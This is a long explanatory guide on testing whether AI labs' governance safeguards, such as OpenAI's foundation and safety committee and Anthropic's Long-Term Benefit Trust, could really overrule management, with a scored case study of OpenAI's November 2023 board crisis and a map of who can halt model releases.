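# How to test whether an AI lab's governance safeguards work before a crisis

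## The bodies that can overrule an AI lab's business side, and why their powers are rarely tested

A mission guardian is a foundation, trust, board or committee with the power to protect a company's stated mission against commercial pressure. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes such guardians at two leading AI developers. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints and removes the directors of the business, and a safety committee within the nonprofit can halt the release of a model. At Anthropic, a trust elects most of the directors. An override is a guardian's decision to stop or change something that management wants to do.

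Both labs set up unusual structures because their founders expected safety and profit to conflict eventually. According to McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, the theory is that a developer focused only on profit will make unsafe choices whenever those choices bring in more money. Government may not catch the mistake, since regulators tend to know less about the technology than the companies do. So the labs gave someone inside the structure the power to say no. There is very little experience to show whether that power would hold up in a real conflict.

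### How control of a company normally works

Shareholders elect the directors, and the directors appoint the chief executive, who runs the business. They approve major decisions and leave the rest to management. The directors' strongest power is to dismiss the chief executive.

Directors also have fiduciary duties, the legal duties of someone who looks after other people's interests. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and deliberate before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own. In a typical company, directors owe these duties to the shareholders, who enforce them with votes and lawsuits, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a *Harvard Law Review* chapter about OpenAI and Anthropic. The lawsuits are hard to win because, under the business judgment rule, courts refuse to second-guess a business decision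 that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest.

If courts leave careful directors alone, a board could hold back a dangerous product and explain that caution was good for the company in the long run. McDonnell and Rozenshtein grant that the rule gives safety-minded managers significant room. But shareholders who dislike the decision can elect other directors without going to court.

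That threat is immediate in young technology companies, because venture capital firms usually want board seats in return for their money. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) cites a lawsuit over the startup NetScaler, in which the venture firm Sequoia ended up with 60% of the company and the founder with 3%. Investors with that much of the vote can replace a board that costs them money, even if a judge would accept the board's reasons.

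### How a lab departs from the normal form

A lab can change what its directors must aim for or who chooses them. It can do the first by becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company materially affects, and a public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's business has been a PBC since October 2025.

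The PBC form allows directors to balance public and stockholder interests but does little to compel them to. Courts in Delaware, where most large US companies incorporate, apply the business judgment rule to the balance directors choose, and people affected by the company get no right to sue. *Amoral Drift* reports that some scholars find the form nearly redundant, since directors of an ordinary company who consider the public already have much the same protection. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* concedes that the form makes it lawful for directors to weigh public interests but doesn't make them directly accountable to anyone except stockholders. A PBC charter on its own therefore leaves little to test, because it doesn't give anyone the specific job of saying no.

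A controlling nonprofit does have the job of overruling the business side when necessary. A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to the charity's purposes and typically choose their own successors. As a rule, only a fellow director or the state attorney general can sue them. When a nonprofit controls a business, as the OpenAI Foundation does, investors in the business can't vote out the nonprofit's directors.

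Foundations own and run companies fairly often in parts of Europe, especially Denmark, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein find the evidence on them mildly encouraging. Foundation-owned companies generally perform as well as comparable ones, often with somewhat less risk and more stability. This is somewhat reassuring about the everyday running of a lab, but it is weak evidence about whether a foundation would overrule the lab's business side, because most of these studies measure financial performance. A foundation-owned company could perform well financially for decades without the foundation ever having to stop managers from doing something profitable.

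Anthropic uses a purpose trust instead. In an ordinary trust, a settlor hands property to a trustee to manage for a beneficiary, who can sue if the trustee does the job badly. A purpose trust serves a purpose and has no beneficiaries, so the settlor (or, failing that, a court) must name someone to enforce it. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) hold no equity in the company, according to Anthropic (2026), which removes one obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic's legal advisers have said that the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. *Amoral Drift* points out that stockholders might well sue trustees who harm the company, but are unlikely to sue trustees who allow something unsafe and profitable. Trustees therefore have much more reason to fear a lawsuit for intervening than for doing nothing.

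The trust's power comes from a special share. A company can issue several classes of share, with different rights to votes and to money, and founders have long used this to sell most of a company while keeping control of it. In 2025, 41% of the companies that went public in the US had more than one class, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Anthropic has five:

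- Class A is the share that the public buys, with one vote each.
- Class N has the same claim on profits and almost no votes. Its holders are mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google.
- Class F is a single share that belongs to the founders' company. It carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters and no claim on profits.
- Class T is a single share that belongs to the trust. It elects a majority of the board, and it has no claim on profits either.
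- Class E goes to employees other than the founders, and votes only on a few matters.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) treats the special Class T share as the foundation of the whole design. The share's power grew in stages, from choosing one of five directors at the start to choosing four of seven now. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Judging a special share therefore requires reading the rules for removing its power as closely as the rules for using it.

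### Why a power held in reserve is hard to judge

The bodies that can overrule an AI lab's business side seldom use their powers. In the best-known attempt, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but pressure from staff and investors led to his return within five days. This single case gives little evidence of how well such powers work, especially since OpenAI has replaced the structure it had then.

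Outsiders also cannot tell why a trust has never blocked anything. Management may never have proposed anything that deserved blocking, or the trustees may have raised a concern privately and persuaded management to back down, which would mean the safeguard worked well. But the trustees may also not have been told about a problem, or may have known and been afraid to act.

Outsiders have also had to work without key documents. Anthropic publicly described the trust in 2023 but kept the trust agreement private for another three years. On 7 October 2026, loops, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, was still piecing together the trust's powers from the company's certificate of incorporation in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026). loops noticed that the certificate mentioned a separate voting agreement, also private, that might bind the trust to choose directors in certain ways.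 On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, still described the trust's provisions as undisclosed. Four days later Anthropic published the trust agreement among the exhibits to its share offering, which Rijo lists in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

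That was an improvement, but an incomplete one. Rijo found large parts of the commercial contracts blacked out, including the revenue targets to which Google can tie $30 billion of funding. Those targets matter to directors who guard the mission because holding back a model may reduce revenue, which may delay money the company was counting on. Outsiders who can't see the targets can't work out how much pressure those directors would be under. The published papers also have gaps. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, did not recall any explicit mandate in them that the board should have the final say on releasing a powerful but dangerous model.

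A body that can overrule management has little reason to do so on a small matter, and doing so would use up goodwill. Its power is therefore likely to go unused until a great deal of money or many people's safety depends on it. By then its members may have only days to act, and they would be learning how the power works while other people tried to stop them.

### A control on paper and a control in use

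When auditors examine a company's financial controls, they ask separately whether a control is well designed and whether it operates. A control is well designed if it would prevent the error it targets when competent people with the right authority follow it as written. It operates if those people actually follow it.

A company might require two managers to sign any payment over $10,000. An auditor checks the design of this rule by reading it and tracing who can release money. If a clerk can split an $18,000 payment into two of $9,000, the design is bad, however faithfully the managers sign. The auditor checks the rule's operation by pulling, say, forty large payments from the past year and looking for two signatures on each.

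Lawyers can check the design of an override in much the same way. Checking its operation is harder because there are too few past overrides to sample. Stokel-Walker similarly distinguishes the legal right to intervene from actually intervening. A clean legal opinion about a trust is evidence that the right exists, but it is hardly any evidence that five trustees would use it in a crisis, under pressure from the chief executive.

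Because there is no usable sample of past overrides, a tester has to produce evidence deliberately, in four main ways. In a legal review, lawyers read the charter, trust agreement and contracts to find anyone who could lawfully block, delay or undo an override. In a tabletop exercise, the real decision-makers talk through an invented emergency with a facilitator. In a live drill, they use the real people, channels and systems at low stakes, for instance by ordering a one-day hold on a minor release. In a pressure test, the tester works out what staff, investors and suppliers could do to reverse an override, and how much of that pressure the decision would survive. The legal review tests how the safeguards are designed, and the live drill comes closest to testing how they operate. A tabletop exercise falls somewhere in between, because it shows what people say they would do.

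### What takeover defences and emergency exercises can teach

The most famous defence against an unwanted takeover is the poison pill, a shareholder rights plan that dilutes anyone who buys more than a set share of the company without the board's consent. Like an override, a pill is a power written into a legal document and hardly ever triggered. But pills have a long public record, because bidders with a lot of money at stake began challenging them in court in the 1980s, and judges had to decide what a board could and couldn't do. That record is about the closest thing available to a history of reserve powers being challenged.

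The labs also borrow directly from takeover defence. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, Anthropic's board splits into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have gone and their special share lapses. Companies once favoured this arrangement because a hostile buyer would normally have to win two annual elections to get a majority.

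The comparison is weak because a lab's guardian may face a different opponent. A pill protects a board from an outside buyer. Management usually sides with the board, often because the buyer threatens managers' jobs, and readily gives the board facts, lawyers and bankers. A lab's guardian may have to overrule the lab's own management, which controls much of the information the guardian relies on and directs the engineers who would have to carry out its order. A halt to a release also lasts only as long as employees go along with it, whereas a pill requires very little from staff because it works by issuing cheap shares to every shareholder except the buyer.

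Employees and suppliers are a bigger source of pressure on a lab than buyers are. *Amoral Drift* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic shielded their boards from shareholders but left them exposed to "superstakeholders", groups such as employees and big technology suppliers with a large stake in the company's future profits. The chapter predates OpenAI's restructuring and Anthropic's stock market listing, but its concern still applies. Rijo's account of the Anthropic contracts shows that the companies that sell it computing power also lend it money and buy its shares. A poison pill can't stop a supplier from withholding chips or a research team from resigning.

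Emergency exercises cover some of what takeover law leaves out. Hospitals, banks and fire services rehearse rare disasters because learning only from real ones would be too dangerous. They know how to write a believable scenario, introduce new developments during the exercise and record what went wrong. A trust or a board committee can copy most of these methods.

An override drill can't copy the shared purpose of a hospital's mass-casualty exercise, where everyone wants the patients to live. In an override, some of the people in the room stand to lose money or their jobs if it succeeds, and some may sincerely believe that it is a mistake. Guardians might spend most of a real crisis arguing about whether to act, while nobody in a fire drill argues about whether to leave the building. Fire services can also check whether the crews that drill well perform well at real fires, but nobody can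 yet make that check for an AI lab's guardians.

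## Setting a pass mark for an override

Before testing an override, a tester must decide what counts as a pass. "The trust works" is too vague to check. For an override to succeed, the guardian must learn of the problem, decide to act, act with legal force, get people to carry out the order, and outlast the pressure to reverse it. Any one of these five steps can fail even if the other four work.

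### What each step requires

1. Learn of the problem. The guardian has to hear of a danger while there is still time to do something about it. Good evidence would be a log of past warnings that reached the guardian within days, some of them from people who don't report to the chief executive. The step has failed if the guardian first hears of a danger from the press. This failure is hard to notice from the inside, because a guardian whom management keeps in the dark has the same empty inbox as one with nothing to worry about.
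2. Decide. Enough members have to meet, understand the problem and vote. The best evidence is a set of dated minutes in which they chose between real options and gave reasons, preferably including a choice that management disliked. A reasoned decision to leave management alone also counts. Failure usually looks like delay, with members asking for one more report until the product has launched.
3. Act with legal force. The decision has to bind the company. A tester should be able to point to the clause that grants the power, the people who must sign, and an outside lawyer's opinion that management couldn't lawfully ignore the order. The step has failed if the order turns out to be only advice, or if a judge suspends it.
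4. Be carried out. The evidence here is in the lab's systems: engineers have blocked the release or withdrawn access to the model. Failure might mean that customers can still reach the model through a partner's cloud service, or that managers comply so slowly that nothing changes.
5. Outlast the pressure. The order has to remain in force after staff, investors and suppliers have had time to object. A reversal is not always a failure, since guardians may discover that they were wrong. It is a failure if they give way while the evidence of danger stays the same.

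### How the steps multiply

Suppose that each of the five steps works 90% of the time, and that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at another. The chance that all five work is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The override would fail in roughly four emergencies out of ten, even though each step would seem fairly reliable when tested alone. For the whole override to work 90% of the time, each step would have to work about 98% of the time.

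One weak step also limits how often the whole override works. If four steps each work 99% of the time and the fifth works half the time, the override works about 48% of the time. Perfecting the other four would raise that only to 50%, so a tester with little time should look for the weakest step first.

Independence is a doubtful assumption, though, because one cause can damage several steps. If the chair of a trust is an old friend of the chief executive, for example, that friendship could cause failures at all five steps. The chair might play down a warning, argue for waiting, take a week to sign the order, accept management's assurance that engineers are working on it, and be the first to propose a compromise when staff complain.

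The 59% figure is unreliable because several steps can fail for the same reason. In an extreme case, a trust has a friendly chair 10% of the time, and every step fails under that chair and works under any other. Each step then works 90% of the time, and so does the override as a whole. If instead no two steps ever fail on the same occasion, the five 10% risks add up and the override works only 50% of the time. A 90% score on each step is therefore compatible with an overall success rate anywhere from 50% to 90%.

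The extreme case gives the highest figure, 90%, but that is an average over many chairs, and a trust has one chair at a time. While a friendly chair holds the post, the chance of a successful override is zero, and a test run under the previous chair would have found nothing wrong. Fixing the steps one by one wouldn't help much. The trust would need a different chair, or a rule that lets other members act without the chair.

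The same factor can also help one step and harm another. Secrecy makes it easier for a board to decide before management can interfere, but it leaves staff and investors unprepared for the decision, which makes the decision harder to sustain. Nobody has enough data to estimate real percentages for an AI lab, so the multiplication is useful mainly as a warning that five decent marks can still mean a poor overall chance of success.

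### Missed alarms and false alarms

A missed alarm is an override that fails when needed, and a false alarm is one that a guardian uses when it should not. The 59% figure concerns only missed alarms. A guardian that blocked every release would have no missed alarms at the deciding stage, but it would be useless.

Even an accurate guardian may produce more false alarms than justified ones, because dangerous releases are presumably much rarer than acceptable ones. Suppose a lab plans 50 releases and one should be stopped. A guardian has a 90% chance of stopping that one and a 4% chance of wrongly stopping each of the others. On average, it will stop about two acceptable releases (49 × 0.04) and 0.9 dangerous ones. Whether that error rate is acceptable depends on how much harm the mistakes do. Two unnecessary two-week delays would be worth accepting to prevent a catastrophe, but it is less clear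 that two mistakes would be if each were enough to destroy the company.

People who worry most about missed alarms expect guardians to give in, or never to act at all. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of companies to shed their social commitments under market pressure. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* applies the term to the pressure that superstakeholders put on OpenAI and Anthropic. A lab can drift this way without making any single decision that looks like a betrayal. McDonnell and Rozenshtein add that a guardian that exists mainly on paper could do harm by leading regulators to oversee the lab less than they should. They also think slower progress may be worth accepting to reduce a truly existential risk, which supports tolerating some false alarms.

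The opposite worry is that a guardian acts wrongly and cannot be removed. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, describes a paper by the legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, who argue that mission guardians can hurt investors and cause the very thing they wanted to prevent. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Unilever owned the company but could not easily remove its independent directors. McDonnell and Rozenshtein see the same weakness in boards that choose their own successors. Such boards might be incompetent, self-dealing, or sincerely mistaken about their mission.

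The two camps disagree most sharply over whether investors should be able to remove a guardian. Fried prefers Anthropic's arrangement to OpenAI's because, by his account, a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors can end the trust. He expects guardians who know this to back off when investors strongly object. Fried considers this a sensible limit on their power, but someone worried about missed alarms would see it as the way the override will fail. Both can be right about how guardians will behave. They disagree about whether a missed alarm or a needless override would be worse, and a legal review can't settle that.

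A test made up entirely of real emergencies rewards a guardian that always orders a stop, so the pass mark should also cover cases where the guardian should leave management alone. Better information at the first step should reduce both missed emergencies and unnecessary overrides. Making an order harder to reverse protects bad decisions as much as good ones, so it is risky when the guardian is badly informed.

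### Why the mark has to come first

If nobody sets the pass mark before a test, people can choose one afterward that supports the result they wanted. Management wants to tell investors and regulators that the safeguard works, the guardians want to look competent, and outside critics may want the safeguard to fail. For example, people might call a board thorough for taking nine days to decide, just because nine days turned out to be enough. Medical researchers register the main outcome they will measure before a trial starts for much the same reason.

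For a test about halting a model's release, a written pass mark might read:

- A warning from the safety team reaches the guardian within 24 hours, by a route that the chief executive cannot block.
- The guardian votes within the next 48 hours and records its reasons.
- It issues a binding order on the same day as the vote.
- Engineers stop the release within six hours, including on partners' platforms.
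- The order stays in force for 30 days, unless the guardian finds in writing that someone has fixed the danger or that there never was one.

These numbers are only illustrations, and a lab that releases models every few weeks may need shorter time limits. The final condition matters most because it distinguishes changing one's mind from giving in. The tester should also write down who will judge the result and what the guardian should do in each false-alarm case.

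### OpenAI in November 2023, day by day

The attempt by OpenAI's board to remove Sam Altman is the best available case for trying out the method. The board belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the business.

On Friday 17 November, the board removed Altman as chief executive and as a director. In its announcement (OpenAI, 2023), the board said that he had not been "consistently candid" with it and that this had hindered its work. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and said it expected a "seamless transition". Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his position as chairman and soon quit. The four remaining directors were OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three independents, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

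The transition went wrong over the weekend. Altman held talks about coming back, and Fortune (2023) reported that Murati, the board's own choice, was planning to rehire him and Brockman. On Sunday night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch.

Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, then gave the staff somewhere else to work. On Friday, Nadella had responded to the dismissal by promising to stand by Murati and the team (*A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, 2023). On Sunday he announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft with colleagues to lead a new research group, and promised them the resources they needed. Microsoft was also willing to hire any other OpenAI employee who wanted to follow, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

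On Monday 20 November, employees sent the board a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Tech Monitor reported an early count of 505 signatures, and The Irish Times reported that 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed by the end of the day. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. Investors were considering legal action, customers were contacting rival labs, and the head of Salesforce offered to match the salaries of OpenAI researchers who joined his company. The other three directors still refused, and were prepared to find out whether the staff would really leave.

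Many employees also had money at stake. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the dismissal had endangered a nearly completed sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading both the purchase and the investors' effort to bring Altman back.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Shear had been in the job for about 72 hours, by his own count in Fortune (2023). Of the directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo kept a seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. According to Heeter and Clark, in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*, the share sale was soon going ahead again, and investors were due to buy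 up to $1 billion of stock, possibly more.

Altman formally returned as CEO on 29 November. In messages to staff that day, Altman and Taylor announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board, and Altman wrote that OpenAI had not lost a single employee. So the employees' threat to leave, which did most to defeat the board, never had to be carried out, and nobody knows how many of the 747 who made it would have left.

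On 8 December a committee of the new board, made up of Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board had described its reasons accurately and acted within its broad discretion. It also found that the directors had rushed, had given key stakeholders no notice, and had not made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to answer their concerns. The firm concluded that his conduct did not require his removal.

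### Scoring the five steps

Any pass mark we set for the 2023 override now will be influenced by hindsight. The closest thing to a standard set beforehand is the board's own announcement. The directors expected Murati to run the company smoothly while they looked for a permanent successor, and they clearly did not plan for their decision to be reversed after four days.

| Step | Mark |
|---|---|
| Learn of the problem | Unknown |
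| Decide | Passed |
| Act with legal force | Passed |
| Be carried out | Failed |
| Outlast the pressure | Failed |

If the former directors are right, the board was poorly informed through ordinary channels. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information for years and that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter (Fortune, 2024). McCauley testified in 2026 that the directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what he told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Some of what they did learn came from Sutskever, who testified at the same trial that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for them (RTÉ). A warning that takes a year to assemble would fail most sensible time limits. The mark is still "unknown" because the directors acted without a full inquiry and may have heard only one side.

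The second step passes because the directors made a decision they knew the chief executive would oppose. WilmerHale's criticisms concern whether the decision was good, which is a question about false alarms. The third step is the clearest pass of the five. The directors had the power to dismiss Altman, he lost his post at once, and he got it back through a negotiated agreement, not because a court found the dismissal invalid.

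The fourth mark is open to argument. Someone who had defined success as "Altman stops being chief executive" would give it a pass. By the board's own standard it failed, because within two days Murati, whom the board had chosen to lead the company, was trying to bring Altman back. She testified in 2026 that he was at times deceptive with her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), so her objection can't have been simple faith in him. An executive can evidently share a board's complaint and still reject its remedy. A tester therefore needs to ask the people who would carry out an order what they would do, not just whether they are worried.

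There is little doubt about the last step, since the decision did not last a week. The directors who gave way had no new findings about Altman's candour to rely on, as the new board commissioned its inquiry more than two weeks after agreeing to take him back. That makes the reversal hard to defend as the correction of a mistake. What had changed since Friday was the pressure on the directors. Working out how much of it came from loyalty and how much from the share sale is harder and needs a separate method of measurement.

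The case also shows why it is a poor assumption that the steps are independent. Sutskever supplied evidence for the first step, took part in the decision, told the staff on Sunday that Altman would not return, and signed the letter against the board on Monday. When he changed his mind, the board lost a vote, a witness and its only link to the research staff at once. Giving no notice probably helped the directors decide without interference, but it also left them with no successor, investor or group of employees ready to defend the decision.

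### What remains disputed

People still disagree about whether the board removed Altman over safety. Shear said he had checked before taking the job, and that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023). WilmerHale also found that the decision came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Some caution is reasonable, because the firm was working for a committee of two directors who had joined the board as part of Altman's return, and OpenAI published only a summary. But the summary contains findings awkward for both sides, and Shear, whom the old board had appointed, gave much the same account.

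Those statements are stronger evidence against a dispute over a particular product than against any safety concern at all. A board that can't believe its chief executive can't judge whether the company is being careful. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released a model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a governance expert paid by Musk's side, testified that no board should accept such conduct even if the model proved safe. If the allegation is true, trust and safety were nearly the same issue in that case. It remains an allegation, and Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he wasn't trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

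The trial did not settle whether the directors had been right to fire Altman. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims were about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the court could reject them without ruling on the directors' decision.

The episode could therefore be either kind of error. If Altman's conduct justified his removal, it was a missed alarm, because the override failed when it was needed. If not, it was a false alarm, and staff and investors forced the board to reverse its decision. WilmerHale found that his conduct did not require removal, but removal could still have been justified. Fried avoids the question by judging the directors on the outcome. Altman is still in charge, and the directors who cared about safety have gone, as have leading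 researchers who shared their concern. This fairly describes how badly the attempt went for the directors, but it doesn't show whether leaving Altman in place would have been safer.

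## Mapping who can stop what at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have rewritten their rules since the fight over Sam Altman's firing, so a tester must first find out who can stop what today. The simplest way is to draw up a table in which each row is a decision that a mission guardian might want to block or force: releasing a model, training one, dismissing the chief executive, merging with another company, or changing the company's charter. The columns show who may act, by what vote, on what information, and who can undo the result.

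The answers should come from charters, contracts and trust agreements, with a clause number beside each one, because press releases often describe a power without its exceptions. If nobody has a power, the tester should write "nobody" instead of leaving a blank. It also helps to note what happens if whoever holds the power does nothing, because an undecided committee blocks a model release that needs its approval but allows one that it can only halt.

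Each cell is then marked known, secret or ambiguous. A cell is known if a public document, or a report on one, gives the answer. It is secret if the answer is in a document the lab hasn't published, and ambiguous if the public evidence supports more than one answer. The ambiguous cells need attention first, because in a crisis each side will pick the reading that suits it, and a court may not settle the matter until long after the release.

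### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's current structure dates from October 2025. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the company first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024, and she and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, pushed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge. Both had a say because the nonprofit is a Delaware charity with assets in California. Each agreed not to object, in exchange for a list of commitments.

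Most of the detail is in a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025). It ties the foundation's control to a special class of share, Class N, which is unrelated to Anthropic's nearly voteless Class N shares. While the foundation holds these shares, it appoints the business's directors and can remove them. The business also needs the foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, to sell itself or its material assets, or to alter its charter in ways that particularly hurt the foundation's shares.

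A lawyer should check two points in the memorandum's wording. It gives the foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them, which leaves open whether other shareholders can remove them too. The foundation must also approve new shares that vote on directors, except for some Class B shares, such as those the company issues to buy another business. That exception would be unnecessary if Class B shares carried no such vote. Both may be harmless drafting quirks, and the company's certificate of incorporation should resolve them.

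The foundation's most direct power belongs to its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can demand safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even when the model's risk falls within the company's own limits. Management therefore can't overturn a halt by showing that the model passed its tests.

Normally, though, the chief executive decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Stokel-Walker explains that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards before Altman or a designated substitute makes that decision.

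It is unclear whether the SSC must approve each release or may only stop one. The memorandum provides for a contract between the foundation and the business that gives the committee "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice" over actions relating to safety and security. An approval right suggests that the committee must agree before each release. But "effective" and "current practice" could also describe a committee that is told about releases and speaks up if it objects. OpenAI must give the contract to the attorney general, but the memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to publish it. A tester should ask for the contract first, because it determines whether a release can go ahead while the committee is still deciding.

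It is also unclear whether the SSC could stop a training run. The committee oversees safety practices in both the development and deployment of models, and training is clearly part of development. But the only drastic remedy named in the memorandum is halting a release. The committee could argue that pausing a run is a safety measure like any other, and management could reply that OpenAI isn't releasing anything. The same dispute could arise over a model that OpenAI uses only internally.

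On safety and security issues, the directors of the business and SSC members may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the balancing that the law normally requires of a public benefit corporation. But the memorandum doesn't define a safety and security issue, so anyone who wants financial interests considered has a reason to call an issue commercial. If a coding model might help hackers, for example, managers could describe delaying its release as a decision about product timing.

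The committee's information comes mainly through its chair, Zico Kolter, who must sit on the foundation's board and cannot sit on the company's. The chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives whatever its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety. These rights are strong, but they depend on what managers tell the company's board. If managers withheld information from the board, as Helen Toner says Altman did before 2023, the chair wouldn't receive it either. Another clause might help, because it requires the business to give the foundation reasonable access to its staff, research and models free of charge. If the two disagree about what the foundation reasonably needs, the foundation's board decides. The SSC could try to use this clause to question engineers directly.

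### Who could undo a halt at OpenAI

The foundation's board is the body most likely to undo a halt. It granted the SSC its powers in a written resolution of September 2024, and a board can normally take back powers it has given to a committee. OpenAI has promised the California Attorney General advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but hasn't specified how many days. The 21-day notice period in the memorandum covers only a change of control of the business, a change to its mission, a cut to the foundation's share rights, and a move of either headquarters out of California. In principle, then, the board could notify the attorney general and weaken the committee on the same day.

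The board might not need to change the committee's authority, because it could replace the members instead. The California memorandum doesn't require notice of a change in membership. Delaware's broader condition covers "significant changes in corporate governance", which might well include replacing a committee during a dispute.

These terms require notice of a change but don't let either attorney general veto it. The 21 days give California time to hire experts at the foundation's expense and to go to court if necessary. OpenAI can't cancel the memorandum on its own, because that requires both parties' written consent.

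The overlap between the two boards makes a reversal more likely. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the people deciding whether to back the SSC may already have supported the release it stopped. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks it is hard for such directors "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Directors on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties to each, but the company's chief compliance officer helps provide it.

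The attorneys general asked for only modest separation between the foundation's board and the company's. Within a year, one foundation director besides the SSC chair had to be off the company's board. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment fits the Delaware Department of Justice's published condition, which calls for at least two directors who serve only the foundation. California's version refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the foundation's board in October 2025.

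Investors, by contrast, have no obvious way to remove the foundation. It would lose most of these powers if it gave up its Class N shares, but only its own board can decide to give them up.

The memorandum gives no voting rule for the SSC. Under Delaware's default rule, more than half the members must attend a meeting, and a majority of those present decides. If only three members of a five-person committee attend, two votes could be enough to halt a release.

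| Decision at OpenAI | Who may act | By what vote | On what information | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release a model | Known: the chief executive decides, and the SSC can halt it | Ambiguous: probably a majority of the SSC at a meeting | Known: the SSC chair gets what the company's directors get | Ambiguous: probably the foundation's board |
| Train a model | Ambiguous: management, perhaps subject to the SSC | Secret: depends on the SSC's contract with the business | Known: as for a release | Ambiguous: probably the foundation's board |
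| Dismiss the chief executive | Known: the company's board, whose members the foundation can replace | Ambiguous: normally a majority of directors | Ambiguous: depends on what managers report | Known: the company's board, old or new |
| Merge or sell the company | Known: the company's board, with the foundation's written approval | Ambiguous: normally a majority of each board, plus any shareholder vote | Known: California gets 21 days' notice of a change of control | Ambiguous: a court might, if an attorney general sued |
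| Change the charter | Known: the foundation must approve changes to the mission or its own rights | Ambiguous: normally a majority of the foundation's board | Known: California gets 21 days' notice of those changes | Known: a later amendment, or a court |

### Anthropic's seven board seats

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no obvious equivalent of the SSC's power to halt a release. It chooses directors, who make the decisions. The certificate of incorporation that loops examined before the IPO required Anthropic to notify the trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. This is weaker than the power to block important decisions that Bilanz described. After receiving notice, loops assumed, the trust would try to stop those actions through its directors.

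Anthropic's final prospectus sets out how its directors are elected. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, so the founders, with 50.1% of the votes, can choose all three even if every other shareholder opposes them.

This change is recent. Before the IPO, holders of common stock elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, the chief executive and the president, and investors with voting preferred stock elected a third director, Yasmin Razavi. The investors have since lost their separate seat. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked shareholders to approve the founders' new voting power.

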